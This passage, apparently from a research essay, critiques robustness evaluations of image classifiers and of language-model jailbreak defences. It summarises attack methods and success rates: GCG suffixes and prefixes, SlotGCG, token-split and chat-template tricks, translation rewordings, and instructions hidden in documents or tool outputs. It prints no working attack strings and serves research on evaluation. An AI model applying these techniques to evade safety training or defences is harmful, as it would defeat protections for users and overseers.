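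Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection, and on MNIST it made accuracy under the grid search worse. The adversarially trained classifier scored 1.2%, compared with 26% for the ordinary one.

Gradient search, the usual method, also failed. With full knowledge of the model, 200 gradient steps fooled the ordinary classifier slightly less often than one random guess. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss rises and falls many times as the angle and position change, so a gradient search gets stuck on a low peak. An evaluator who added rotations to the threat model but kept using gradient search would have reported 62.7% accuracy instead of 2.8%.

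Once the researchers knew about the problem, they reduced it considerably. They trained classifiers on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture, then classified each input by a vote over the predictions for several transformed copies. Accuracy against the grid search rose from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10, and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a small printed patch that makes a classifier output "toaster" wherever the patch appears in a scene, and they made no attempt to hide it. A standard attack fits δ to one picture, but they chose the patch that gave "toaster" the highest average probability over many pictures, positions, sizes and angles. When they put the printed patch on a table next to a banana, a classifier went from 97% confident of "banana" to 99% confident of "toaster".

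"Adversarial Patch" tested each patch size on 400 pictures against five ImageNet classifiers. Each picture got one patch in one random place, so retries cannot explain the patch's success. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, worked much less well, so the effect did not come only from adding a toaster to the scene. The attacker does all the computation beforehand, and anyone with a printer can reuse the patch. The patch was weaker against a phone app that was not used to design it, and had to fill a large part of the picture to work.

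These experiments each tried one new kind of change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wanted to know how a defence copes with attacks its designers had not planned for. Their test, ImageNet-UA, uses six attacks that developers should not train on: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of a picture, and artificial fog, snow and patterned noise. The attacker optimises each one, for example by choosing the direction of the snow. For each attack, a classifier's score is

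100 × (its total accuracy at six attack strengths) / (the total accuracy that training against this very attack achieves).

The final figure is the mean over the six attacks, so it doesn't fall merely because the attacker gets six tries at each picture.

An undefended classifier scored 14.0 on six held-out attacks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks with a bound of 4 raised that score to 42.3. When Kang and colleagues raised the bound to 32, the classifier's score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its score on the held-out attacks fell to 31.8. A developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have seen steady progress and missed this drop.

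Training against ℓ2 attacks transferred much better to other attacks. It raised the held-out score to 50.7 and helped against every attack except fog, though accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, raised another classifier's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pictures. So norm-bounded training can protect against quite different attacks, but the amount of protection depends on the norm and on ε, and can't be inferred from ℓ∞ accuracy.

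More recent results show a large gap between accuracy against the attacks used in training and accuracy against other attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The classifier kept 51.0% accuracy against those attacks, but only 6.3% against one that smoothly warps the picture. It classified just 1.3% of pictures correctly under all twelve attacks in the test. That measure allows the attacker twelve tries at each picture, but the warping attack alone accounts for most of the drop. Average accuracy across the twelve attacks was 48.7%, so reporting only the average would have hidden the problem.

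Dai and colleagues got the best result against all twelve attacks by also penalising the classifier during training for changing its output when they added random noise. Accuracy against warping rose to 42.3%, but the classifier labelled only 8.4% of pictures correctly under every attack. Accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell by about ten points, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by more than seven.

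Retraining after each new attack is another option, but it can make a classifier less robust to earlier attacks. When the researchers retrained an ℓ2-robust classifier on warping alone, its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. Their method reduced this drop, and a classifier trained with it on four attacks in turn correctly labelled 34.9% of pictures under all four.

### The case for the norm ball

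Mangal and colleagues defend the ball despite these objections. They acknowledge that it is too narrow, because real attackers don't stay within it, and also too generous, because it gives the attacker control of every pixel the classifier receives. But they regard robustness within the ball as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails on changes nobody can see is not fit for a security-critical job.

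This is correct, because anyone free to make large changes can also make small ones, so a weakness inside the ball is also a weakness against most of the freer attackers further down Gilmer and colleagues' list. But meeting the requirement is useful only if it makes attacks harder, and it does little to protect a stop sign that anyone can knock over. It can also reduce accuracy on unmodified pictures. In Engstrom and colleagues' table, training against ℓ∞ attacks raised the error rate on those pictures from about 7% to 20%. Mangal and colleagues respond that this loss is not inevitable. If pictures of different things always lie at least 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, though developers still have to find a way to train one.

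They also call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds. This claim is well supported for the mathematical tools. Researchers have adapted their proofs to bound an angle of rotation instead of pixel values, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) presents a certified defence against patches. The evidence is mixed for the trained classifiers, since Kang and colleagues' ℓ2 results support the claim but the MNIST rotations count against it.

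Perhaps the best argument for measuring pixel changes is that nobody can write down exactly when two pictures mean the same thing. A second model could measure similarity, but then an attacker could fool both models at once, and any proof that relied on the second model would be unsound. This explains why researchers kept to a measure they knew was crude, but not why so many used only that measure, since a rotation of up to 30 degrees is just as easy to define exactly.

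The remaining argument is about certification. Attackers have repeatedly broken defences that had only passed tests against known attacks. A certificate with bound ε gives a guarantee that testing cannot: every picture within ε of the input gets the same label, whatever method the attacker uses, including methods nobody has invented yet. Evaluators can then report verified robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies. Mangal and colleagues prove that, if true classes are far enough apart, no attacker who stays within ε can push expected accuracy below this share.

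Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that users will read more into "certified" than it means. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would be certified on every picture and wrong on most of them. Verified robust accuracy avoids this problem in testing, where the evaluator knows the right labels, but nobody knows them after deployment. A picture that an attacker has already altered to get the wrong label can therefore still be certified. If the attacker stayed within ε of the original, Mangal and colleagues' guarantee still applies, and a certified label is the one the original would have received. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotated pictures. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so only trusted users should see them.

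The WPA2 proofs were likewise correct only about the attacker they described. A certificate also depends on the program that issues it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., 2025) reports that a published certifier approved any output in which every class had the same score. An attacker who knew the model's weights could search for an input that produced such an output, and the program would certify that input for any ε.

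### Vision-language models

Newer vision models learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, an influential example, trained on hundreds of millions of such pairs and can sort pictures into categories that a user describes in words. It is still vulnerable to small pixel changes. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) reports that a change of no more than 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm is enough to make CLIP misclassify a picture. Because these models also recognize written words in pictures, an attacker can also attack them by writing the wrong label on an object.

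Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on attacks of this kind and on other difficult images. Six were versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist small pixel changes. These were right on 31.6% of photographs of objects with misleading labels physically attached, and on 34.2% of unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier had consistently got wrong. Plain CLIP did better on both, although the two groups did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet pictures. SigLIP2, a family of models trained with a different method and different data, had no such fine-tuning but did best in nearly every test.

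*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) tests a remedy for misleading text that does not involve pixel distances. When the researchers put a text sticker naming the wrong class in the middle of ImageNet pictures, the accuracy of standard models fell to 48.3%. Their own model accepts written instructions about what to look for, and telling it to ignore text improved its accuracy significantly. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) finds a physical gap as well, since wrinkle-like distortions still fool vision-language models.

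Researchers now describe the convention more carefully than they did in 2018. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the norm ball is "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Practice has changed less. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) still presents PGD as the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tunes its defence against ℓ∞ attacks and then tests it on "unseen threats", but these are ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

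## Suffix attacks: tests that put the adversarial text only at the end

Researchers who attack language models acquired a habit of this kind in 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automatic search for adversarial suffixes. GCG leaves the harmful request as the user wrote it and adds a short run of tokens after it. The attacker wants the model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, because a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. The search therefore tries to lower the loss

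L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix),

which falls as that opening becomes more probable. An attacker can't nudge a token slightly, as one can a pixel value, so GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one it tries, and repeats. The result usually looks like gibberish. One suffix that Zou and colleagues found for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, worked on 84% of 100 requests that had played no part in the search. The search needs the model's weights, but suffixes found on open models also worked on some closed ones.

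### How the end became the default

The method does not require the adversarial text to come at the end. The algorithm takes a list of the positions the attacker may change, and in one experiment Zou and colleagues let the adversarial tokens make up the whole prompt. In the suffix attacks, they kept the request intact because they wanted one string that would work with whatever the user asked. A string in front of the request would also have met that aim.

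Later researchers mostly adopted GCG's whole setup. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) appeared two months after GCG and used its default settings, along with its rule that an attack succeeds if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. One version of erase-and-check, another 2023 defence, deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and screens the rest for harmful content. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), two widely used benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, then standardised the attacks so that researchers could compare results. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) still defines GCG as an attack that appends a suffix.

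For more than two years, hardly anyone checked whether the end of the request was the best place for adversarial text. It was a reasonable first guess, since the end is closest to the reply.

### Moving the text to the front

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested adversarial text at the start of the prompt. They drew 100 requests from AdvBench, the list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and attacked five open chat models with about seven billion parameters each. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

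The researchers ran the GCG search with the adversarial tokens in front of the request, which produces an adversarial prefix. They also tested each finished prefix or suffix at the opposite end of the request, without searching again. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Prefix, in front | Prefix, either place | Suffix, at the end | Suffix, either place |
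|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60 | 61 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral | 71 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 2 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna | 83 | 99 | 91 | 97 |

Searching for a prefix instead of a suffix helped on only one model, Qwen, where it raised the success rate from 45% to 60%. On Mistral it lowered the rate from 94% to 71%, and on the other three models the suffix was ahead by one to eight points. Across the five models, suffixes averaged 56% and prefixes 52%, so an evaluator who could test only one position would have done slightly better with the suffix.

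Even the Qwen result needs caution, because the GCG search is partly random. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran GCG five times against Llama 2 7B with different random seeds, and the success rate ranged from 44% to 68%. Eddoubi and colleagues report one figure per setting, so a 15-point gap could be partly luck.

Moving a finished suffix to the front, which conventional tests leave out, added very little to the success rate, with gains of six points on Vicuna, one point on three models and nothing on Mistral. Moving a prefix to the end added more, up to 16 points on Vicuna, where the rate rose from 83% to 99%. Those extra successes came from text at the end of the prompt, where evaluators already look, although a conventional test would not have included these strings.

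The gains were much larger when Eddoubi and colleagues found strings on other models and used them against Vicuna. Suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded on 24% of requests when they stayed at the end and 73% when success in either position counted, which is the 49-point gain that Eddoubi and colleagues emphasise. Suffixes from the other three models gained 36 to 44 points. No other target gained more than 15 points from strings found elsewhere, and Qwen and Llama 2 gained at most one, because almost nothing transferred to them.

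Vicuna seems to be unusually easy to break with text in front of the request. Prefixes optimised on other models worked on 48% to 54% of requests to Vicuna in their original position. Eddoubi and colleagues did not report a control with random text of the same length in front, so it is hard to tell how much of Vicuna's weakness depends on the optimised string.

### Two places or two attempts

Counting a request as broken if either placement works gives the attacker two attempts, and by the best-of-K formula a second attempt can succeed by luck alone. Eddoubi and colleagues ruled this out by testing each placement once at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose its most probable token. Repeating a test with the same placement would have added almost no successes, so changing the position did alter the result.

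Running the search again and putting a different suffix in the same place might be a better use of a second attempt than moving the first suffix. Eddoubi and colleagues did not measure this, but Zou and colleagues ran a similar test, trying four suffixes, all at the end, against OpenAI's models at temperature zero. On GPT-4, the best suffix worked on 34.5% of 388 requests, and at least one of the four worked on 46.9%. On GPT-3.5, one suffix worked on 47.4% and another on 79.6%, and at least one of the four worked on 86.6%.

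So the attackers gained about 12 points on GPT-4 while keeping the adversarial text at the end. That is twice the largest gain Eddoubi and colleagues got by moving a suffix on the model it was made for. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Zou and colleagues used four strings instead of two. Even so, a defender can't tell from these results whether the white-box gains, those on models whose weights the attacker has, call for attention to position or to repeated attempts. The gains of 36 to 49 points on Vicuna are harder to attribute to a second string, though only a control could confirm the cause.

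*DeRAG* (2025), which attacks systems that look up documents before answering, has the same ambiguity. On one set of 100 queries, a prefix and a suffix each succeeded on 31, and at least one of them succeeded on 45. The prefix and suffix worked on partly different queries, but two separately optimised suffixes might also have done so.

Real chat services usually sample their replies, so an attacker could succeed on some of the remaining requests by repeating the same prompt. The advantage of moving the adversarial string would then shrink as the attacker made more attempts.

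Judging two replies per request also gives the judge two chances to record a false success. Jeong and colleagues had people check their GPT-4 judge's verdicts. On Qwen 2.5, the judge counted 98% of GCG attacks as successful, compared with 68% for the people. Eddoubi and colleagues used different instructions and a strict threshold, so their judge may have been more accurate, but false successes could easily produce the one-point gains in their table.

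### Testing every position

Jeong and colleagues also tried the positions inside the request. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they inserted five adversarial tokens at every possible position in turn, ran a short GCG search against Llama 2 7B each time, and recorded the final loss. The end position did not give the lowest loss for any of the 50 requests.

This sounds like strong evidence against the end, but it is weaker than it looks. A request of 14 tokens has 15 positions, counting both ends, and many AdvBench requests are about that short. Suppose that all 15 positions were equally good and that only chance determined which one had the lowest loss. The end would win 1 time in 15, or about 3 times in 50. The probability that it would never win is

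(14/15)^50 ≈ 0.03.

With 20 positions this probability rises to about 8%. So Jeong and colleagues saw no wins, whereas an ordinary position would have had two or three.

The scan does count against the end *usually* being the best place. If the end were best for at least 6% of requests, the chance of it winning none of the 50 would be below 5%. But an average position among 15 is best for only about 7% of requests, so the scan is only modest evidence that the end is worse than average. It also compares one search at the end with the luckiest of about 15 searches, and a lower loss does not guarantee that the model complies.

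The full SlotGCG attack gives better evidence. It spreads the adversarial tokens over several positions in the request, and Jeong and colleagues compared it with ordinary GCG using the same number of tokens and the same maximum number of search steps. Across six models, the average success rate rose from 66.7% with GCG to 80.0% with SlotGCG. Nearly all of the increase came from the three Llama models, where the rate rose from 52% to 80%, 58% to 78% and 56% to 82%. The rate rose six points on Vicuna and did not rise on Mistral or Qwen.

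Random variation in the search cannot easily explain the improvement on Llama 2 7B. Over five seeds, SlotGCG scored between 70% and 86%, while GCG's best run scored 68%. However, SlotGCG changes more than the position of the adversarial text. It also breaks up the request with inserted tokens, which may make it harder for the model to recognise as harmful. The suffix-only test therefore missed some of the model's vulnerability, but position alone may not account for the gain.

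Testing only suffixes is especially misleading when the defence is also designed for adversarial text at the end. Against the version of erase-and-check that deletes tokens only from the end, GCG, which adds only suffixes, succeeded 0% of the time and SlotGCG 52%. SlotGCG also did much better than GCG against some defences that do not focus on the end of the prompt. A version of erase-and-check that deletes tokens from random places let through 24% of GCG attacks and 70% of SlotGCG attacks. Against SmoothLLM, which tests several randomly altered copies of the prompt, GCG succeeded 22% to 44% of the time and SlotGCG 76% to 86%, depending on the kind of alteration. The other four defences showed little or no difference. For example, a filter that rejects improbable text stopped both attacks completely, and both succeeded 16% of the time against Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens for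 harmful content.

### Explanations that fit only suffixes

Researchers have also tried to explain why suffixes work, again mostly by studying text at the end. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer, attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

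Just before a chat model starts its reply, it processes a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens, almost all the successful attacks failed. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the last of these tokens as other kinds of suffix, while the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared in some layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to hijack more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55.

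They then built a defence that weakens the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to these tokens. On a difficult set of GCG prompts, it cut the attack success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma and from 60% to 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. It also lowered Gemma's scores on tests of general ability by about two points.

Eddoubi and colleagues tested a similar account on prefixes. In successful attacks, they measured how much attention the reply's tokens gave to the adversarial text and to the request. With suffixes, the adversarial text received more attention in the later layers, as earlier work had found. With prefixes, the request received more attention in most layers, even though the attacks had worked. Early layers gave the prefix more weight, which partly supports the account, but not in every case.

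This does not refute Ben-Tov and colleagues, who measured a different quantity. They also compared GCG suffixes with other text in the same place, so closeness to the reply cannot explain the difference they found. But high attention in later layers now looks specific to successful suffixes, and a monitor that relied on it could miss a successful prefix. Their defence covers all of the user's text and might work against prefixes, but they tested it only on suffixes.

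### The same text in different tokens

Evaluators make several choices about the input without noticing, including where to put the adversarial text and how to divide the input into tokens. The program that divides it, called a tokenizer, always splits a given string the same way, although the model's vocabulary usually allows many other splits. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" are also valid tokens. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found that models can still understand text split in unusual ways, even though they were trained only on the standard split. Safety training appears to carry over to such text less well than understanding does.

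Geh and colleagues searched for token splits that made a model more likely to comply, without changing any characters in the request. They scored replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and relevant answer. On AdvBench requests, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.023 with the standard split, 0.073 with a GCG suffix and 0.275 with an altered split. But on Gemma 2, GCG scored higher than altered splits on two of three sets of requests and about the same on the third.

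A smaller experiment split one harmful request at random, with no search. Splits further from the standard one tended to score higher. Each score was an average over many replies, not the best of them, so extra attempts cannot explain the increase.

Whether this is a blind spot depends on the attacker's access. A chat user sends text, which the service's tokenizer splits in the standard way. An attacker running an open model can supply the tokens directly, but can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which makes the new attack less important.

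### Newer models

The open models in both position studies date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and neither study tested a frontier model from 2026. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that the latest models resist GCG suffixes better. This fits *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), by Tan, Li and colleagues. With a reduced search, their attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests against a tiny Qwen model but only 4.0% against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025. They did not vary the position of the adversarial text.

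A low GCG score is not evidence that a model resists suffix attacks in general. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a stronger suffix attack that succeeded on all 40 open models tested, including GPT-OSS-20B. When an attack already succeeds every time, moving the adversarial text to a better position can only reduce the effort the attack takes.

Jeong and colleagues did test newer closed models. They optimised one set of tokens on Vicuna and added it to 388 harmful requests sent to other models, with GPT-4 as the only judge. Spreading the tokens through the request, instead of putting them all at the end, raised the success rate from 3% to 51% on GPT-3.5. The rate rose from zero to 1.8% on GPT-4o and from zero to 3.6%, or 14 requests, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two increases are small, and the judge may have inflated them. But an evaluator who tested only the suffix would have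 reported no successes on either model.

Prompt injection, where the attacker can use ordinary sentences and needs no gradient search, provides clearer evidence about position. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that rank documents by relevance. They hid the same instruction at the beginning or the end of a document and counted how often the model then preferred that document, in about 4,100 trials for each setting. Each figure below comes from one placement, so extra attempts do not affect it.

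When Qwen3-32B chose between two documents, an instruction that redefined relevance succeeded 95% of the time when placed at the end and 58% when placed at the front. On a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the instruction worked better at the front, where it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 84% at the end. When Qwen3-32B chose among four documents, the two positions were nearly equal, at 96% for the end and 99% for the front. An earlier study of the same attack had suggested, from a limited comparison, that position made little difference.

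The strongest position also varies in other settings. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) moved the harmful request itself through a prompt of about 20,000 tokens. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the attack worked best with the request at the beginning. *ToolHazard* (2026) placed hidden instructions in the data that software tools return to an AI agent, and instructions in later fields were more effective. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that one position is strongest for every system, and would need to test at least the beginning and the end on each one.

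## One wording, one setting and one response

Evaluators who vary the position of the adversarial text usually still write each harmful request in one way, run each attack with one choice of settings, and collect one response. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes a single response per prompt, often at temperature zero, as the common standard for safety benchmarks. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, with almost no randomness at zero.

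Testing each request with one wording, one setting and one response keeps an evaluation cheap and easy to repeat. It is hard to measure what this misses, because trying a second wording or setting also gives the attack a second attempt, which may itself raise the success rate.

### Five wordings of 370 requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and prepared five versions of each: the original English (the "canonical" wording), a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They fixed the versions in advance so that every model received the same text, and sent each one once to each of five models at temperature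 zero. A Claude model judged whether each reply gave useful harmful content. Its verdicts closely matched a person's on a sample of 185 replies, in both Chinese and English.

On average, changing the wording made little difference. Zhou and colleagues compared a new wording with the original 20 times, and only six of the differences were statistically significant. In five of those six, the new wording led to fewer unsafe replies. In the sixth, the Chinese translation raised GPT-4o-mini's share of unsafe replies from 7.6% to 13.5%. Few requests changed outcome in any single comparison, so the tests could have missed smaller effects.

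The results change when a request counts as broken if any of the five wordings works. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe reply.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

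The union is 1.3 to 2.3 times the figure for the original wording. (Zhou and colleagues put the top of the range at 2.2, but their results for GPT-4o give 2.3.) On Gemini 2.5 Pro, all four new wordings lowered the rate, three of them to below 8%, yet an attacker who tried all five wordings would have succeeded on nearly twice as many requests as with the original alone. The new wordings stopped the attack on some requests but let it succeed on others, which a comparison of averages hides.

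The attacker also got five attempts instead of one. To find out whether that explained the increase, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times at temperature zero to two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's repeated replies still differed in wording 98% of the time, but the judge's label never changed for any of the 370 requests on either model. Repeating the prompt would therefore have gained the attacker nothing, and the rewordings account for the whole increase of 9.2 points on GPT-4o-mini and 6.2 on DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues did not run this control on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the increase was largest.

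The control doesn't show how much repetition helps an attacker at the higher temperatures chat services usually use, because repetition helps least at temperature zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of requests received more than one label at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0.

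Some of the changes at temperature zero came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical replies for nine of the requests to Qwen 2.5. Larsen also counted a move from refusal to partial answer as a change. Zhou and colleagues checked only whether a reply was unsafe, which may help explain why they saw no changes. Even so, five tries with one wording at temperature 1.0 might break as many additional requests as four new wordings did at temperature zero. Testing this would require comparing repeated tries with new wordings at the same temperature and with the same number of attempts.

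Zhou and colleagues offer a second argument that the union does not come merely from repeated draws. If the five wordings had succeeded independently at the measured rates, the unions would have been 26% to 58%, well above the 12% to 28% they observed. This is inconclusive, because the calculation treats every request as equally easy, and plain retries would fall short of those figures too.

Another possibility is that almost any edit would have had the same effect. If a model is close to the line between refusing and complying, a trivial change of wording may change its response, and rewording is then just a way to resample at temperature zero. The results on harmless prompts fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues put 250 harmless prompts through the same rewordings, and 6% to 18% of them were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other.

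Under either explanation, testing only the original wording underestimates what a persistent attacker can get, but the fixes differ. If models are particularly weak against questions posed in Chinese or as hypotheticals, developers can train on those. If any rewording just gives the attacker another random draw from the model's possible responses, such training would do little, and developers would need to make refusals more consistent or limit repeated attempts.

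### Translation into sixty languages

For some models, the choice of English matters a great deal even on average. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) turned 200 HarmBench requests into templates with replaceable words and used them to generate versions in 60 languages. It tested open models at temperature zero, with another model as the judge.

Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated prompts. Llama 3.3 70B's compliance rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. Olmo would therefore look safer than Llama in an English-only evaluation and less safe in one that used other languages. These are average rates per prompt, so the large number of translations does not inflate them.

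The templates changed the wording as well as the language. For a second set of 500 requests, from a collection called WildGuardMix, Neuwinger and colleagues also report results for the templates in English, which helps separate the two effects.

| Model | Original English | English templates | Translated templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2.8% | 4.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7% | 11.9% | 5.6% |
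| Gemma 4 31B | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For Olmo, most of the increase in success rate came with translation. For Llama, the English templates nearly doubled the success rate, but translating those templates cut the rate by more than half. Qwen3.5 refused almost every request in every version, so evaluators who tested it only in English would have missed very little.

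The effect of paraphrasing depended on the requests. On WildGuardMix, paraphrased templates broke all seven models compared more often than the main template did, by up to 3.7 points. On HarmBench, they were mostly slightly less effective. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest this is because a paraphrase mostly repeats HarmBench's plain demands but alters the elaborate framing that many WildGuardMix requests depend on.

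They also changed individual words within a template. On Apertus 70B, a Swiss open model, 14.4% of the translated WildGuardMix templates produced an unsafe answer with the first choice of words, and 25.8% did with at least one of up to five choices. Trying more words again meant making more attempts, although at temperature zero, sending the first version five times would probably have gained an attacker little.

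The study's largest numbers are the least informative. Each HarmBench request had about 870 translated versions, and at least one version of every request broke Olmo. As Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge, this measures what many attempts achieve. At an average attack success rate of 13.7%, 870 attempts would almost certainly break any typical request. The figure for Qwen3.5 is more informative. Its average rate was only about 0.3%, at which 870 independent attempts would still break more than 90% of requests if all were equally easy to break. Only 42% broke, so the model's failures were concentrated on fewer than half of the requests.

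### The format around the message

Evaluators also keep the format of the conversation fixed. Chat models learn to expect a template, in which special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Software usually adds these tokens. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that users don't have to follow the template, even though the model does. They sent 520 AdvBench requests to eight then-current models, first in the normal format and then in altered versions of it.

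Leaving out the special tokens raised the success rate, as judged by the safety model Llama Guard 2, from 0% to 50% on Llama 3 8B and from 6% to 77% on GPT-3.5. Replacing Llama 3's template with others, however, left its rate below 2%, and doing the same with Mistral lowered its rate from 23% to between 5% and 9%. The strongest changes placed text in the part of the template reserved for the model's reply. One of these raised the rate on Claude 3 Opus from 0% to 48%. Each figure comes from a single variant of the format, so the increases are not a result of trying several variants.

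Even one added space can make some models comply with harmful requests. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, put a space after the template and tested 100 AdvBench requests. The attack success rate rose from 3% to 100% on Vicuna 7B, but stayed at 0% on Llama 2 and rose only to 3% on Llama 3. They trace the effect to training text, where a space that is its own token usually comes before a number, so the affected models tended to begin a numbered list instead of a refusal.

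The 100% figure is probably too high, because Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. When Jiang and colleagues removed the special tokens from Vicuna's template, they measured a success rate of 91% by checking for refusal phrases, but 40% using Llama Guard 2.

As with altered token splits, whether the format is a blind spot depends on the attacker's access. Jiang and colleagues could not remove or replace the special tokens on Gemini or Claude because those services did not allow it. An attacker could simply retrain an open model, so accidents may be a better reason to test the format there. Lin and colleagues discovered the effect of the extra space through a mistake in another experiment, and a company could make the same mistake by deploying an open model with a slightly wrong template.

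### One setting for each attack

Many attacks have settings of their own, and researchers often report a result for only one combination. Maple and colleagues want them to publish union coverage and a second figure, the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if all the settings work equally well and close to 1 if one setting works and the rest almost always fail. A high value means the published success rate is far from typical.

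Their main example is PAIR, the rewriting attack. They ran each of its three sets of instructions with one, two and three rounds, for nine settings in total. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the average across all nine was 39.7%, which gives a VSM of 0.425.

Much of this spread comes from the number of rounds, which is part of the attack budget. When every setting uses three rounds, the average is 59% and the VSM falls to 0.14. An attacker who can run three rounds has no reason to stop after one, so 0.14 better describes how much the choice of instructions matters. The VSM also depends on which settings researchers include, since adding useless ones lowers the mean and raises the VSM. It is most relevant to an attacker who has to choose a setting blindly, and less relevant to one who can test them all first.

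Maple and colleagues conclude that the three sets of instructions are complementary, each reaching requests that the others miss. Their own table allows a simple test of this. If the three runs succeeded independently of one another, with every request equally easy, the share of requests broken by at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three separate success rates. After one round on Mistral-7B the rates were 19%, 17% and 24%, which gives a union of 49%. The observed union was 48%.

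| Model and rounds | Each set alone (%) | Union if independent (%) | Union observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one | 19, 17, 24 | 49 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B, two | 42, 31, 47 | 79 | 75 |
| Mistral-7B, three | 53, 55, 69 | 93 | 88 |
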